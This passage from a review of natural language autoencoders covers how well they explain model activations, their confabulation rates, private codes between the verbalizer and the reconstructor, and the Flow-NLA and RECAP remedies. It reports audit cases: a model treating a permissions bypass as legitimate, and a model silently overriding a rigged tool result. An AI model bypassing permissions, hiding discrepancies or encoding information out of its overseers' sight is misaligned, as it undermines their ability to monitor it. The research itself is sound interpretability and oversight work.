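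Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every test of an oracle use tasks it can't solve by recovering nearby text, and include a comparison without activations. Both controls would also suit NLAs. One could give an NLA activations from identical phrases in different situations, and have a language model write explanations from the nearby text alone. If readers did as well with the language model's explanations as with the NLA's, the activations would have added little.

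### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

Karvonen and colleagues made a large-scale comparison of this kind. Three of the four had also worked on the original NLA paper. Their system, CHIVE ("Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits"), finds unexpected behaviour in a language model and then edits the prompt to see what causes it.

In one example, Gemma 3 27B described code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, although the code returns values from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had evidently caused it.

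The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into questions about whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. The ineffective edits were also plausible, since CHIVE had selected each one to try.

Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the edit would work. In some runs, it could also make up to five requests to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. One request to the NLA could cover 32 tokens. Opus was not allowed to change the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment.

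None of the three tools improved the predictions for Gemma 3 27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when the researchers had another model spend a night improving the instructions for using the tools.

The tools influenced the predictions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In the `randomNum` example, the NLA's explanation mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which helped Opus identify the misleading names. Other explanations left out the relevant information or gave the wrong cause.

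The NLA's explanations usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were generally visible in the transcript anyway. Opus needed information on whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and the explanations stated such a connection for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that worked.

This helps explain why NLAs can do well on models with planted secrets and still fail here. A secret word stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. In the CHIVE experiments, the cause was in the prompt and was hard to pick out from everything else there. Activations at one layer may not contain the connection between the cause and its effect, or the tools may fail to express it.

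Despite this result, NLAs may help with other questions. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Safety audits often look for hidden beliefs or attempts to deceive, which the activations may represent more clearly. It is also unknown how many of the outcomes anyone could have predicted without running the experiment.

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply the result to Anthropic's system cards. A statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" reassures readers because it suggests that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had thought this was wrong, even though the statement appears to describe only a belief. The researchers consider an NLA explanation only suggestive evidence that the behavior depended on the belief, and recommend testing this by changing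 the prompt or the activations where possible. They also want system cards to distinguish what only the tool revealed from what a reader could learn from the transcript.

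## False statements in the text and attempts to reduce them

An NLA's explanations often contain *confabulations*, statements that the source text contradicts or does not support. One example is the line about a white jacket in the explanation of the carrot couplet. Researchers can measure how common confabulations are by checking explanations against the text. The rates below cover only claims about the text, not claims about what the model plans or believes.

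### How many statements are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each explanation into claims and judged whether the text supported them. The text supported claims about its theme much more often than specific claims. Researchers who later retrained the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B gave the rates as 64 per cent for themes, 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention.

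*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. In one test, a language model acting as judge compared each claim in an explanation with the source text and labelled it supported, contradicted or unsupported. *Assertion risk* is the share of claims labelled contradicted or unsupported. In another test, the judge saw only the explanation and had to answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the true continuation from ten candidates. All figures in the table are percentages.

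| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | Correct continuation picked | Assertion risk | Share of the explanation's tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

One example shows that an explanation can be useful but mostly false. In the source text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader could still work out that the text had just revealed somebody's real name.

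The definition of assertion risk is strict. The judge saw the text only up to the token being explained, so a correct statement about what the model was going to write next, like the "rabbit" in the couplet, could count as unsupported. Language models also make mistakes when judging. Even so, the rates are too high to take a specific statement in an NLA's explanation literally.

### Whether training makes it worse

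Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, but others have found that it rises. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B, assertion risk and the number of writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences, both increased as the reconstructions improved. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a "confabulation index", but this index averages assertion risk with writing defects, so the correlations don't isolate false claims. In the retrained NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims that were true of the text fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end.

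The flat rate comes from Claude models, which are probably far larger than the models in the reruns. The reruns also had a much lower limit on explanation length, and each team used a different judge. Any of these differences could account for the disagreement.

Another possibility is that the explanations in the reruns became more specific. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts that have opposite answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer with the right explanation and with the other text's explanation. After the warm start, the right explanation made the correct answer roughly 2 to 3 times as probable. Within a few hundred training steps, this rose to between 3 and 11 times. Specific claims are wrong more often than general ones, so a verbalizer that learns to be more specific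 may add errors along with information.

### Which parts of an explanation earn the score

A few words may be enough to bring the reconstructed vector close to the original. Explanations usually end with a paragraph about the last token, because Claude's warm-start descriptions did. With the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, deleting this paragraph damaged the reconstruction far more than deleting the two before it. The researchers who retrained the Qwen2.5-7B NLA also trained one on warm-start descriptions containing only the last paragraph. It reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full version. Statements about the subject or the model's intentions, which usually come earlier, may therefore affect the score little.

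The same researchers tested how much an NLA depends on the truth of the descriptions used in its warm start. They told Claude to write descriptions that were related to each text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal. The researchers trained one NLA on false descriptions and another on ordinary ones, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in the NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new texts.

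| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs have almost the same final FVE, although one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other. A reader could not tell from FVE alone which one had learned from false descriptions.

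The second NLA probably scores so well for two reasons. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make every statement false. Since the last paragraph matters so much, this may have been enough for a high score. The false claims may also have varied consistently with the text, so that the reconstructor could learn what each kind of falsehood indicated.

Reinforcement learning did remove some of what Claude had added. In another run, every warm-start description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps, because a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information. When Claude instead added a love of Carthage throughout each description, 9 per cent of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 steps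 and 0.6 per cent after 200.

This is only partly reassuring, because training removed additions that did not help the reconstruction. Suppose Claude tended to describe models as suspicious whenever a text contained an unusual request. Those descriptions would give the reconstructor information about the text, so the habit could survive training even if the model under study had no suspicion. The experiments used one small model and 20,000 documents, and larger NLAs may depend less on their warm start.

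### Grounded claims

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tests whether the reconstruction depends on individual claims. The test takes an explanation $z$, changes a single claim $c$ to a different one, and has the reconstructor read both versions. If $\tilde r$ is the reconstruction score, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the effect of the claim is

$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

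where $z_{\neg c}$ is the changed version. A claim is *grounded* if the score falls by more than a set threshold.

The test covered 1,517 specific claims in explanations from Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations had a high average score of 0.84, but only 2.1 per cent of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2 per cent at 0.02 and 1.6 per cent at 0.10.

These percentages are lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. In a control using a topic known to be in the activation, the method recovered the topic only 28 per cent of the time. The result also depends on careful editing, since one language model that made the changes often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times as large. The reported figures come from a model whose edits were valid 99.3 per cent of the time. Even if the true share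 is several times 2 per cent, most specific claims contribute little to the score.

Many of the details are probably missing from the activation, since linear probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general meaning of the text. A verbalizer that has learned to write in detail has to guess the missing ones, which would explain why themes are much more reliable than details.

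Paraphrasing the explanations preserved 89 per cent of the score, while hiding their content words left only 4 per cent. This is further evidence that the reconstructor depends on words about the right subject, but not much on how the explanation combines them into statements.

### Private codes

A claim can also be grounded and false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* shows this with small language models trained on artificial stories. Each story has five facts: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point between the third and fourth facts, so it cannot contain the activity or the ending.

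In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror and would go on to paint and find a shell. This explanation had a reconstruction score of 0.94. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11, and "paint" by 0.14. Changing "Mia", the one correct fact, lowered it by only 0.01.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor were apparently using the false words as signals, much as the CycleGAN used faint patterns in a map. Such a *private code* appeared in all five runs with standard training. Replacing the reconstructor with one that has never seen the verbalizer's output can expose the code. Between 53 and 89 per cent of the coded words were grounded with the original reconstructor, but only 8 to 23 per cent were with the independent one, while the true claims stayed grounded.

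Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden coding in the Claude NLAs and found little sign of it. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled the paragraphs and translated the text into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training.

These findings don't conflict, because the tests detect different codes. Paraphrasing would disrupt a code that depended on exact wording or paragraph order, but not one in the content. In a French version of the story, Mia would still be at a market with a mirror, and a reconstructor that can process French could still use those words.

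Removing contradictory claims and shortening the explanation to two or three sentences also each lowered the FVE of the Claude NLAs substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both changes remove information, so a drop is not clear evidence of a code. However, at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, so the drop after removing such claims is compatible with false claims helping the reconstructor.

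It is still uncertain whether large NLAs develop private codes. With Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text, changing a word the verbalizer stated affected the reconstruction in 48 per cent of cases, although only 6 per cent of the words were true. For a large NLA, swapping in an independent reconstructor would test this better than paraphrasing.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

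Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the reconstruction test itself, so better training at the same task would not solve it. Their argument has four steps:

1. The test compares the original activation with the reconstructed one, and never compares a claim with the facts.
2. If two texts lead the reconstructor to the same vector, they receive the same score, even if one is true and the other false.
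3. Part of a text may be enough to identify the activation. The rest may hardly move the reconstructed vector, or may move it for reasons unrelated to its truth.
4. A good score therefore shows that the text contains enough to identify the activation. It does not show that the text correctly describes what the activation does.

One example is the explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor can use the first part to narrow down the vector. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the reconstructed vector.

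The first two steps follow from the formula for the reward. The third is a claim about real explanations, and the results above on grounding and on the last paragraph support it. A deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues complicates the third step by showing that the score depends at least partly on whether claims are true. On average, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text harmed it more than removing an unrelated false claim.

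Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right subject. A false claim about the right dynasty is closer than a claim about football, and true claims are the closest on average. They also note that all the deleted claims were about the text, not the model's thinking. This is a fair reading of the result, but because closeness correlates with truth, it is still some evidence of truth. The evidence is weak, since the differences were noisy in individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

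A second objection comes from the steering experiments, in which changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation changed the numbers Opus 4.6 chose. Šekrst and Geld accept that the word pointed to a state that affected the choice. But the intervention showed this, and the reconstruction score would not have. They also think the result leaves open whether that state was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

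Their argument therefore applies to explanations supported only by a good reconstruction, and does not rule out confirming an explanation in some other way. But they point out that people want to use NLAs to find hidden goals and deception, and in a production model the truth about these is usually unknown, so the NLA's claims can't be checked against it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the argument on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test used the reconstructor in place of a human reader, turning several candidate explanations into vectors and ranking them by their similarity to the original activation. When the other candidates were explanations of other conversations, the right explanation ranked first in all 320 comparisons. When they were copies of the right explanation with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the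 unaltered explanation ranked first only 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This pattern fits the argument's prediction, but the second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 35 cases. Its standard error is 6.7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 47 to 73 per cent. The test also assumes that the NLA's explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 per cent of the claims by Anthropic's NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted, so many comparisons may have been between two false claims. The result is better evidence that a single claim hardly affects the reconstruction than that the reconstructor can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

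Denamganaï also had another model reword the explanations without changing their meaning. This moved the reconstructed vector only 2.1 per cent of the distance to the vector reconstructed from another activation's explanation. Like Anthropic's paraphrase tests, this result is evidence against the explanations containing a code in their exact wording.

### Flow-NLA

Simple remedies have not helped much. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, generating five explanations and keeping the one that a judge rated most truthful reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7 to 68.8 per cent. When the verbalizer was rewarded for grounded claims, its reward rose because it merged and rearranged sentences, but separate tests found no increase in grounded claims.

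Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They noticed that the usual reward can fail to credit a true, informative statement. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point east, north, west or south. An explanation correctly states that it is horizontal, which rules out north and south. The reconstructor must return a single vector of length 1. If it returns east, the squared error is 0 when the activation points east and 4 when it points west, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the errors for the four directions are 0, 2, 4 and 2, which also average 2.

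No other guess would do better. For activations and reconstructions of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the mean of all the activations that the explanation $z$ could refer to. East and west cancel out, as do all four directions together, so the mean is zero with or without the explanation. The statement halves the number of possibilities and earns nothing.

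Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a$ and $b$ set the amounts of activation and noise in the copy. The reconstructor uses the explanation to help remove the noise. Suppose the activation points east, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy lies halfway between east and north. Without the explanation, the best guess is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Given the explanation that the direction is horizontal, the reconstructor can rule out north and choose east, which reduces the error almost to zero.

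The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of $a^2/b^2$. At −8 the copy is nearly all noise, and at 8 it is nearly all activation. The integral approximates how probable the explanation makes the activation. In the example, the statement that the direction is horizontal now earns about log 2, or 0.69, which is the value of halving the possibilities.

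The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary training. The first three numeric columns are percentages, and the last is the average number of writing defects per explanation.

| Model and method | Questions about the text answered correctly | Correct continuation picked | Assertion risk | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 79.7 | 97.6 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
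| Gemma 3 12B, ordinary | 84.2 | 96.2 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B, ordinary | 77.5 | 96.0 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

The explanations are about as useful as before and contain fewer false claims. One reason may be that training can now reward a verbalizer for a vague but true statement, so it encourages invented details less. On a third test of usefulness, predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did slightly better for Gemma and slightly worse for the other two models.

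More than 60 per cent of the claims are still unsupported or contradicted. The improvement is mostly that assertion risk stays near or below its level after the warm start instead of rising. The new reward does not check claims against the text either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge it may still favour unsupported wording. They also warn that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

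### RECAP

No reward can make a verbalizer read a detail that the activation doesn't contain. RECAP (short for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors"), the method proposed in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, therefore trains the model under study to keep certain information readable. The researcher chooses the content in advance, for example whether each of 64 words has occurred recently in the text. Small linear classifiers then try to read this content from the activation while the model learns to predict text. Training minimises

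$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{heads}}(h(\theta), y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_{\text{LM}}$ is its usual prediction error, $L_{\text{heads}}$ is the classifiers' error on the correct answers $y$, and $w$ sets how much the second error counts.

After training, the researcher discards the classifiers and fits new probes to the activations. This guards against the model learning an encoding that only the original classifiers can decode. If a verbalizer's output then states that a chosen word occurred, the researcher can compare that statement with the probe's prediction.

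With the artificial stories, the new probes recovered all the chosen content. Verbalizers trained on these models described that content correctly almost every time, and none of the five runs produced private codes. With Pythia-160M, only about 45 per cent of the words the verbalizer stated were true, compared with 6 per cent for a model trained without RECAP. The probe was more reliable than the text. Given one true and one false claim from the verbalizer, it rated the true one higher about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP. It also remained reliable when an adversary rewrote explanations to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high.

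RECAP protects only the words that the researcher chose to list. For other words, the probe did no better than without RECAP, which seriously limits the method's use for discovering a motive or belief that nobody thought to list. The method also can't explain an existing model as it stands, because it changes the model's weights. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps when ordinary training continued without the classifiers, so they have to stay in use during any further training. Keeping 64 words readable had no clear effect on how well Pythia predicted text, but keeping 512 readable made its predictions noticeably worse.

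When researchers replaced the activation that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed. RECAP can therefore help show that a claim is true of the activation, but not that the model acts on it.

### How to read an explanation

For now, anyone using an NLA has to expect false statements and allow for them when reading its explanations. The theme of an explanation is more trustworthy than its names, numbers and quotations, although even for Opus 4.6 about a third of the claims about theme were unsupported. The rate of false statements differs so much between NLAs that it is worth checking a sample of a new NLA's explanations against their texts before relying on it.

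Repetition is also a useful sign that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. But neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so a verbalizer can make the same error several times. It can also repeat a word across different models, as with "book", which turned up for nearly every model with a secret word. Comparison with explanations of unrelated texts can show whether a recurring claim is specific to one text.

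Comparing an explanation with the source text catches false quotations and invented names. It also separates claims that repeat the text from claims that go beyond it, such as that the model suspects it is being tested. Claims that go beyond the text need to be confirmed by another method, because none of the measured rates apply to claims about a model's thinking.

In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that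 the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly a model's internal features influence its output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's 92. The graph confirmed that the model had calculated the answer early, but it did not test the references to deception, which remain a hypothesis.
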